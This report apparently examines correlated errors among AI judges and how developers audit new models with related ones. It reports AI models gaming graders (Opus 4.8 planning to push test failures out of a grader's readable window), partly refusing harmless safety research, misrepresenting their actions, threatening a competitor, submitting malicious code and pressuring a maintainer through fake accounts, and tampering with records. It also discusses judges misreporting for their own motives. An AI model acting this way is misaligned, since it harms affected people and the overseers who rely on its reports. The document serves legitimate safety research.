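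Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate in a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similar wording may explain part of the difference in acceptance rates, since the experiment measured similarity from multiple-choice answers and didn't control for the style of the free-text answers.

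Student models also gained less from teachers that were more similar to them. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the teachers, which had already trained on the task, were right 79.2% of the time, and the students improved from 75.1% to 82.5%. The students gained less on tasks where they and their teachers were more alike. This pattern weakened but remained when the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

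One reason is that a teacher can supply knowledge the student lacks. The teacher got some questions right that a copy of the student, trained on the correct labels, still got wrong. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly. There would be fewer such questions if teacher and student already made the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers, so the trend doesn't come from comparing a company's models with each other. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would need to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do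 that reliably.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, questions whether high similarity reveals a common cause. Across 27,842 questions, the median similarity on the CAPA measure was 0.498. Adjusting for question difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018, close to zero, between the models' remaining errors. A separate test of ten models found a small correlation of 0.068 between families. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched groupings by developer.

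The shared errors can still do harm. The adjustment estimates a question's difficulty from how often models get it wrong, so if every model has learned the same misconception, the question counts as hard. The test by Kuai and colleagues has a similar limit, because it uses the other models to determine which questions are hard and which wrong answers are tempting. Both methods can show whether two models share more errors than models generally do, but they don't count errors common to all models. A developer who uses one model to check another needs to know about those errors too, whatever caused them.

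### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often try to reduce the errors of a single judge by asking several and taking the average or majority. If the judges' errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging n judges reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent votes. Three judges would be worth 1.6 votes and a hundred would be worth 2.2. The total can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3, however many judges the developer adds.

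Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine judges from seven model families on four tasks of 1,000 items each. In two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they chose the better of two answers. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had made their usual errors independently.

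| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference, SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanation, AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference, RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

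The usual remedies had little effect. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges that were together worth 1.93 votes. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. Weighting the judges by their accuracy improved the result on MNLI by only 0.2 points.

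For the first three tasks, the gold label was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has definite answers. By a rough estimate, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the first three tasks.

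Other work supports the low count but not the conclusion that panels are useless. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of judge and prompt, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still outperformed every individual judge, while Kohli's panels mostly didn't, partly because weaker judges could outvote the best one. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, so it can't predict whether a panel will beat its best judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the formula is exact for averages of raw errors only if the errors are equally variable.

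Judges built in different ways can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a "decision model" called Jev Noul gave 92 wrong verdicts on medical answers. Three LLM judges made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items, compared with 27.5% expected from independent judges.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tested newer models on longer and more demanding work. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and the study compared the results with the original human reviews and decisions. One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the eight models' combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring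 errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

This figure is similar to Kohli's, but the units differ. The formula counts independent judges like those on the panel, while Wei and colleagues counted human reviewers, whose errors are also somewhat correlated.

According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' scores moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but not closer to the human scores. In another test, nine models acted as the official who makes the final decision. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

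The human decisions are an imperfect standard, because conferences accept some weak papers and reject some good ones. Individual AI reviews can be very good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found them better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a developer could have eight excellent AI reviewers and still get far fewer than eight independent opinions if they make the same mistakes.

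Panels are more useful for finding faults than for scoring. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30, but together all the systems found 93. Only one reviewer has to find an error for the panel to catch it, whereas in a vote the others can overrule that reviewer. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when a developer combines several lists of faults.

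The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Similarly, 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised appeared in none of the eight reviews from Wei and colleagues' AI panel. These figures don't account for valid problems that only the models noticed.

### Why scores can't reveal an error that every judge makes

If three judges score an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with each judge overrating it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that scores alone can't rule out such a shared error. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, so lowering the true quality by any amount and raising every error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Adding judges or combining their scores in a better way can't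 separate the two cases without outside information or further assumptions.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the common error either. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a separate part u of its own. For n judges, these are the variance of the panel's average error and the expected disagreement, which is the variance of the scores around the panel's average:

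variance of the average error = variance of c + (variance of u ÷ n)

expected disagreement = variance of u × (n − 1) ÷ n

With nine judges and a variance of 1 for u, each judge's independent error, the expected disagreement is 0.89 whatever the shared error is. If there is no shared error, the panel's average error has a variance of 0.11. If the shared error also has a variance of 1, the variance of the average error is 1.11, ten times as large. A developer who sends answers to human reviewers only when the judges disagree will never send them the answers that all the judges got wrong in the same way.

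Optimisation makes this worse, because choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab proved an upper limit on the average overrating of the winner among K answers. Apart from any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, and assuming that extreme errors are rare, the limit is:

√(2 × v × log K)

Here v bounds the spread of the panel's average error. Adding judges reduces the part of v that comes from their separate errors but doesn't change the part that comes from errors they share.

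The method of contradictory claims is compatible with this proof because it uses a fact from outside the scores, namely that exactly one claim in each pair is true. It still can't detect an error that both models make consistently.

The error that judges share is hard to measure, even with an outside reference. If the reference wrongly gives an answer a low score, every judge that scored the answer correctly will seem to have made the same mistake. Random errors in gold labels can therefore make judges look more correlated than they are, which is another reason to treat Kohli's results on ambiguous sentences with caution. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the judges with two references removes this distortion, provided the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. They suggest references that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers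 exactly and a judge from outside the panel. Two closely related models would be a poor choice because they may make the same errors as each other or as the panel.

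## How developers use related models to audit a new one

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it deceives users, helps criminals or works around its restrictions. Much of the evidence now comes from an *automated alignment audit*, in which one AI model tests the new model in invented situations and another scores its behavior. The auditing models often belong to the same family as the new model, so any errors they share with it can affect the decision to release it. Anthropic names the models that carried out each part of its audits in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

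### From scenario to score

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A Petri audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. For example, a developer might write one to test whether an AI agent at a letting agency would hide its mistake from a tenant whose deposit it had wrongly kept.

A second model, the *investigator*, turns that description into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the tenant and the manager, and makes up the contents of every email and file the target opens. If the target behaves well, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. It can also write replies in the target's name to see whether the target continues from them. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.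 Researchers also read some of the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models from several developers on 181 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each investigated every model using all 181 instructions, which produced 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript, and the charts show the average of their three scores.

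Averaging scores from different companies' judges dilutes any one judge's favouritism. If only the Claude judge scored Claude models too kindly, by 0.3 points, their average across the three judges would improve by 0.1. But the arrangement still treats targets unequally, because Claude, GPT and Gemini models each had one relative among the judges, while Grok 4, from xAI, had none. Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. Researchers who read its transcripts found that it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. This finding is stronger evidence than the score because other readers can confirm the specific conduct it describes.

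A model's score can also change because the test scenarios have changed. Petri 2.0 added another model that checks each of the investigator's messages and has the investigator rewrite anything implausible. Together with more realistic seed instructions, this reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic read those transcripts, it found that the temptations to take such actions now came later and among more routine material, so some models had missed them.

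### Measuring one behaviour at a time

Petri searches broadly for bad behaviour, while a companion tool called Bloom measures how often a target shows one particular kind. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages. A model first reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and an investigator acts them out with the target. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a *meta-judge* turns the scores and summaries into a report. The main result is:

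elicitation rate = transcripts scored 7 or higher ÷ all transcripts

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. These two models also agreed with each other more than any other pair did. But the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both models.

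In another check, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten odd traits and hid the instruction from both the investigator and the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. A Claude judge can therefore detect a trait that makes another Claude model behave abnormally, which is easier than noticing a fault common to the whole Claude family.

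The choice of investigator also matters, because a judge can't score behaviour that never occurs. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same scenarios with the altered and ordinary versions of Claude. For one trait, growing enthusiasm, the two versions' scores differed by about 6 points with most investigators but only 1 with GPT-5. Opus 4.1 was the best of the four at exposing the traits. A developer may therefore have good reason to use a related investigator, even where a related judge would be a problem.

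The model that writes the scenarios has its own leanings too. When the researchers asked for questions that would test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions that leaned towards the Democrats.

### Who audited Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes a much larger private audit of the same type. Two related models did most of the work. Opus 4.7 was the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8, and Claude Mythos Preview was a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

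| Part of the assessment | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Investigating and scoring about 2,600 sessions | Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" Opus 4.7 |
| Summarising several hundred thousand training transcripts and rating the summaries for concerning behaviour | Opus 4.7 |
| Scoring about 1,000 conversations against Claude's constitution | Opus 4.7 |
| Looking for deliberate underperformance in 780 test transcripts | Mythos Preview |
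| Reviewing a draft of the alignment assessment | Mythos Preview |

A helpful-only model lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so it can play a malicious user convincingly. The two investigators worked from about 1,300 scenario descriptions, and the audit scored several dozen qualities.

On most of these qualities, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, and on several it matched or beat Mythos Preview. Both judges therefore rated the new model at least as highly as themselves on many qualities, which is evidence against simple self-preference. The judges also broadly agreed with each other, since neither found Opus 4.8 significantly better than another model on a quality where the other found it significantly worse. But they belong to the same family, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

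The related models did find faults. The review of training transcripts showed that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 worked out how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic called this growing tendency the most concerning trend in the model's training, but found no resulting rise in bad behaviour.

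Staff also spent more than a hundred hours on the assessment and read hundreds or thousands of the tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts that the tests produced. Models often selected which transcripts people read. In the search for deliberate underperformance, a researcher read all five transcripts to which Mythos Preview had given more than a low score, and none showed clear signs of it. This check would have missed any transcript that Mythos Preview wrongly gave a low score.

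The number of sessions also limits what an audit can find. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 sessions has only about a 23% chance of appearing in an audit of 2,600. Auditors improve these odds by choosing scenarios likely to provoke bad behaviour, but only the kinds they have thought of.

Monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use the model covers more ordinary work, and it found a case where Opus 4.8 tried to get past an AI grader that could read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. The grader kept rejecting the work because some tests had failed, which Opus 4.8 considered a mistake. It planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader could read, where an unrelated grader with the same limit would have missed them too.

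### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview check a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. The model had access to many of the company's internal discussions and could use other agents to search them. It found the draft broadly accurate, with no false statements, but noted that no test specifically measured *training-gaming*, in which a model behaves well in order to do well in training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

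This review can show whether the draft left out or softened a concern that staff had discussed, but it is much less suited to finding a problem that none of them had noticed. Earlier reviews could also influence the model. Before Anthropic told it to avoid earlier reviews, it found the corresponding one for Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar review.

### A relative scores adherence to the constitution

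The constitution test shows most clearly how a related model's judgment can affect the result. Anthropic chose 40 topics on which its constitution calls for something that an ordinary well-behaved model might not do. An investigator built conversations that forced the target to choose between following the constitution and acting as an ordinary well-behaved model would. Opus 4.7 then scored each conversation on 15 qualities, including honesty and willingness to accept oversight, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. Opus 4.8 ranked first or statistically tied with the best model on all 15.

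Anthropic warned that these judgments "may inherit that model's biases". It explained that a target that reasons about a situation the way its judge does may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It doubted that this accounted for much of Opus 4.8's result, and referred to a separate test of whether Claude models favour Claude.

Opus 4.7 scored Opus 4.8 for honesty, but Anthropic had found that some of Opus 4.7's own training, in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8. The finding doesn't show that Opus 4.7 misjudges other models' honesty.

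### The label test

The separate test changes only the name of the supposed author. A small Claude model acts as an agent in a set of transcripts, some of which include unacceptable behaviour, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The model under test scores how safely the agent behaved, from 0 to 10. Sometimes it is told that Claude was the agent, and sometimes that another company's model was:

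label effect = average score with the Claude label − average score with the other label

A positive result means the judge is more lenient towards work it believes is Claude's. Anthropic runs the test with and without telling the judge that the judge is itself Claude, and with and without letting it reason first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured the Claude label, especially when reminded that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of the four versions of the test. The effect was below 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and below 0.1 for an early version of Mythos Preview, too small to distinguish from zero.

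In the later tests for the Opus 4.8 card, the Claude label had no measurable effect on Opus 4.8's judgments. But Opus 4.7 assigned Opus 4.8's constitution scores, and it did favour the label, by up to 0.4 points out of 10. This may matter little here, because all four models in the constitution comparison were Claude models, and a fixed bonus for the name would raise all their scores equally without changing their order.

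The main objection is that the label test measures favouritism towards a name, whereas the warning was about shared reasoning. The text is the same under both labels, so any leniency it causes cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. Anthropic also chose an author that wasn't one of the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work without a label. This makes the label's effect easier to interpret, but it removes much of the similarity that could bias an audit. In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, judges favoured their own work about as much when it carried no names as when it did.

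If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both consider it acceptable to leave out a certain warning, Opus 4.7 will approve the omission under either label. The label effect would be zero, but the score would still be wrong. To test for this, Anthropic could have people or unrelated models score the same conversations, then compare the scores to see whether Opus 4.7 is especially lenient towards Opus 4.8.

### When the target is also the judge

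Mythos Preview helped to audit itself before it audited Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously always used an older model as the investigator, partly to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own output leniently. But Mythos Preview was far better than older models at drawing out surprising and concerning behaviour, and it did so in more realistic scenes. Anthropic therefore ran its audit of Mythos Preview twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, and averaged the scores.

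Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. Mythos Preview never scored significantly better than an older model on a quality in one version of the audit and significantly worse in the other. This test would catch only a large bias, since a judge could exaggerate its own lead or hide a small deficit without causing such a reversal. The two versions also used different investigators as well as different judges, so if Mythos Preview provoked worse behaviour as investigator but judged it more leniently, the two effects could partly cancel. Having both models score the same transcripts would separate these effects.

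The constitution test for Mythos Preview had the same structure as the later one, and the card contains nearly the same warning about inherited bias. A helpful-only Opus 4.6 scored Mythos Preview, which later helped to score Opus 4.8. If all three models had the same blind spot, each judge could miss it in the next model, and no step would look unusual.

### A minimum test for a developer's own rules

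*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether a provider's model satisfies the provider's own specification, according to the provider's own judge. The test is lenient because the provider controls all three, and any preferences the judge and the model share should make passing easier. If the model still fails, at least one of the three is inconsistent with the others.

A fail can therefore be stronger evidence than a pass, even when neither is decisive. If a judge passes 95% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by only about 1.06. A fail halves those odds, because the judge fails 5% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

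### What outside testers covered

Outsiders repeated part of the Opus 4.8 audit with a newer version of Petri. The nonprofit Meridian Labs, which now maintains the tool, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 346 seed instructions on models from several developers and reported scores for six of the qualities. Opus 4.8 had the best results of any publicly available model on nearly all of them. Opus 4.7 was still one of the two investigators and one of the three judges, alongside models from OpenAI and Google. As in the earlier Petri comparison, the chart averages the three judges' scores, so it doesn't show whether the Claude judge gave Claude models higher scores than the other judges did.

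The public version covers about a quarter as many scenarios as the private one and has no real tools, so the investigator has to invent everything the target finds. Anthropic limits what it publishes about its private scenarios because future models might learn about them from their training data and recognise the test. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the main audit in full.

The target can also easily spot simulated scenes. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various sessions were to be tests, it readily told fully simulated sessions from real ones. Anthropic thinks the clues are probably subtle habits of style and storytelling in AI-written text. Scenes that continued real coding sessions on a working computer were harder to identify as tests. A target that recognises a test could behave better during it, but when researchers suppressed Opus 4.8's internal signs of suspecting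 a test, its behaviour changed only modestly.

The UK AI Security Institute also ran tests of its own design on an early version of Opus 4.8. It asked whether the model would sabotage safety research while working as a research agent inside an AI company. These are its results for three Claude models:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sabotage that the testers had started in its name | 1% | 0% | 7% |
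| Partly refused harmless safety research | 14.1% | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Told real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks | 79% | 68% | 79% |

Opus 4.8 never began sabotage itself. The institute advised caution because of the limited scenarios, the artificial starting points and the model's ability to recognise tests. These results support Anthropic's audit on one serious risk, but they provide little evidence about most of the other qualities it covers, such as flattery or encouraging a user's delusions.

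Outside tests of Mythos Preview were less favourable than the internal audit in two areas. Anthropic had found the model's written reasoning more predictive of its behaviour than that of earlier models. External partners found that when an early version of Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way, its output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the testers had started the sabotage, the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The mismatch may still be a serious weakness that an average over many scenarios would hide.

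The other area was business conduct. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had an early version of Mythos Preview compete with older Claude models in a simulated vending-machine business. Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to control that competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept goods a supplier hadn't charged it for. Neither of the older models did any of this. Anthropic had done little testing of long competitive tasks with several agents. It expected the final version to behave better but hadn't been able to give Andon Labs access to that version.

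Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours, including with a large automated audit. The company saw the most concerning behaviour only later, when it monitored real work. Anthropic gave several reasons, including that very long tasks are hard for an investigator to simulate and that the worst behaviour is rare. Using an unrelated model as the judge wouldn't have solved either problem.

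Announcements give much less detail. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it described the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, based on its automated assessment. Readers have to consult the system card to learn how Anthropic reached that result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has separate sections on the audit's potential blind spots, self-recognition bias and Claude's review of the assessment. In the automated audit, the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recently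 disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

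## Whether a judge can see a fault it shares

A *shared fault* is an error, value or disposition that the judge and the target both have. The judge may still notice it in the target, just as most people who interrupt others can tell when someone interrupts them.

A judge can pass a shared fault out of ignorance, because of its values, or because it has a motive to hide the fault. In the tenant example, suppose the assistant and the judge both believe that no landlord may ever charge for faded paint, but local law allows the charge. The judge then passes the wrong answer out of ignorance. If the judge instead notices that the warning about local law is missing but considers the omission acceptable, its values differ from the developer's. The judge could have a motive to hide a fault if the developer has told the assistant to leave out such warnings and the assistant includes one anyway. In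 that case, the judge recognises the disobedience but records that the assistant obeyed, because the judge likes the warnings and expects that an honest report would lead to training that removes them.

Each kind of shared fault needs a different remedy. A developer can correct ignorance by giving the judge the facts, and can often settle a question of values by writing the answer into the criterion. Neither helps much when the fault comes from a motive, because the judge already knows the facts and the rule.

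### The argument that similar judges miss shared faults

The argument has three premises:

1. A judge from the target's family often has the same faults as the target.
2. A judge with a fault is less likely to report that fault in another model.
3. Shared faults are a large enough part of all the target's faults to affect the result.

If all three premises hold, a related judge passes more misaligned models than an unrelated judge of equal ability, and its passes are weaker evidence of alignment. Studies of inherited traits and correlated errors support the first premise, although unrelated models also share many errors. The second premise is the most disputed, and most of the evidence below concerns it.

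To see how much is at stake, take 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are misaligned. The judge passes 95% of the aligned ones, or 855. The rest depends on how many misaligned models it misses:

| Misaligned models the judge misses | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned | Chance that a model that fails is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

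Before the test, a model had a 10% chance of being misaligned. A pass from the judge in the last row lowers that only to 9.5%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

The middle row shows why the third premise matters. If a quarter of the misaligned models shared a fault with the judge, and the judge missed 90% of those and 10% of the others, it would miss 30% of misaligned models overall. That rate looks moderate, but 22 or 23 of the 30 misaligned models that pass would have the shared fault, which is the kind the judge is worst at finding.

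The second premise is nearly true by definition for ignorance, since a judge that believes a false claim has no reason to mark it wrong. There is also plenty of evidence for it, because models often accept the same false claims and choose the same wrong answers. Values and motives are harder to study, and the results are more mixed.

### Condemning what it would do itself

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model used its internet access to submit malicious code to a real software project unconnected to the exercise, and it created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of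 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, replayed the incident from the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. Long tasks overflow a model's memory, so the software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. For each edited summary, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the results of its actions, and separately asked it whether attacking the maintainer would do harm and fall outside the exercise.

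With about four edits on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits, and in 3 of 25 even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Five of the six other Anthropic and OpenAI models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which more often suspected an alignment test. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

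One reason for the gap may be that a judge is asked whether the behavior is acceptable, while an agent working on a task seldom considers that question. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Researchers call this difference a judgment–action gap. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures it by asking a model, as an observer, what would be right in a scenario and then placing the same model in that scenario as the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act autonomously. A model's good answers are therefore an unreliable guide to its conduct. But the gap also weakens the case against related judges, because a model that would commit a fault may still condemn it.

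*EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models score one another against a constitution, gives more weight to the verdicts of models that score well themselves, on the assumption that a model that follows the constitution better also judges better. The gap between conduct and judgment counts against this assumption, because how well a model behaves may be a poor guide to how well it judges. The weighting could also entrench a shared fault, because models that overlook it in one another would raise one another's scores and so gain influence.

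A model's leniency towards its own actions depends strongly on where they appear. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and computer actions presented either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or as the model's own previous turn. On one set of programming tasks, a working patch had a 99% chance of outscoring a broken one when the model rated them in a new conversation. The chance fell to 89% when the model rated its patch in the same response in which it wrote it, mainly because broken patches got higher ratings. In another test, the bias made the model five times as likely to approve a patch after it had obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

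Telling the model that it had written the action did not by itself cause this leniency. The leniency was strongest when the model had just taken the action. A judge that reads a finished transcript in a fresh conversation should therefore avoid much of it, even if the judge and the target are the same model.

A judge can recognise some conduct that the same model engages in. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models in simulated office work to help a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 altered or created records to hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs, and the judge that identified those cases was also GPT-5.5. The judge had precise instructions about what counted as tampering, and it might have detected fewer cases with a vaguer criterion. The published rates also don't show how many cases it missed.

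### Limits of the replay as evidence about judges

Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 about its own task rather than asking it to grade another model's transcript, where a judge usually has to work out for itself what happened.

Mythos 5 was also much less reliable when the summary contained few edits. It often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave this answer more often the further it had got with the task.

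A related judge might find the same poor reasons convincing, especially if it can read the target's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5 justified its conduct in a similar way and the company's monitor would probably not have flagged it. The judge's failure would be closer to ignorance than to a difference in values, because it would condemn an attack on a real person but would not realise that the person was real.

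### Leniency towards a judge's own kind

If models overlook faults that go with their own values, judges should be especially lenient towards targets with a similar character. Garg tested a version of this in November 2026 by training models to have different characters and having them score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

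That counts against a strong tendency to favour one's own kind, but a judge can miss a fault it shares even if it shows no favouritism. If it doesn't count leaving out a warning as a fault, it will be equally lenient towards every target that leaves one out. Garg's finding that character shifts the scores is therefore at least as relevant to shared faults as the small size of the favouritism. The experiment also used stories, and a judge may treat a story by a cruel character quite differently from a cruel act.

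Studies of judges on alignment tests have found similarly small family effects. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored about 450 transcripts on a five-point scale. The Claude judge gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other models, but this gap is unadjusted and may reflect better behaviour by the Claude models. The three judges' scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.77. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three judges from the same companies looked for sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user who is wrong. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each target's overall sycophancy rate, the study found only one family effect, which was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter towards its own outputs.

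Both studies compare judges with one another, so neither would reveal a value that all three judges share. The evidence on value faults is therefore indirect. It suggests that judges aren't much more lenient toward related models, but it doesn't measure how often they miss a fault that is acceptable by their own standards.

### Judges with a reason to misreport

The evidence on motives is more direct. Lynch and colleagues kept the target's conduct the same and changed only what the judge was told its label would be used for. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some operators wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI systems, and others with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the target had followed the operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

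In the standard version, the judge read that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used as negative examples to discourage such behaviour in future models. In the reversed version, it read that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way. Each judge model made 90 judgments in each version.

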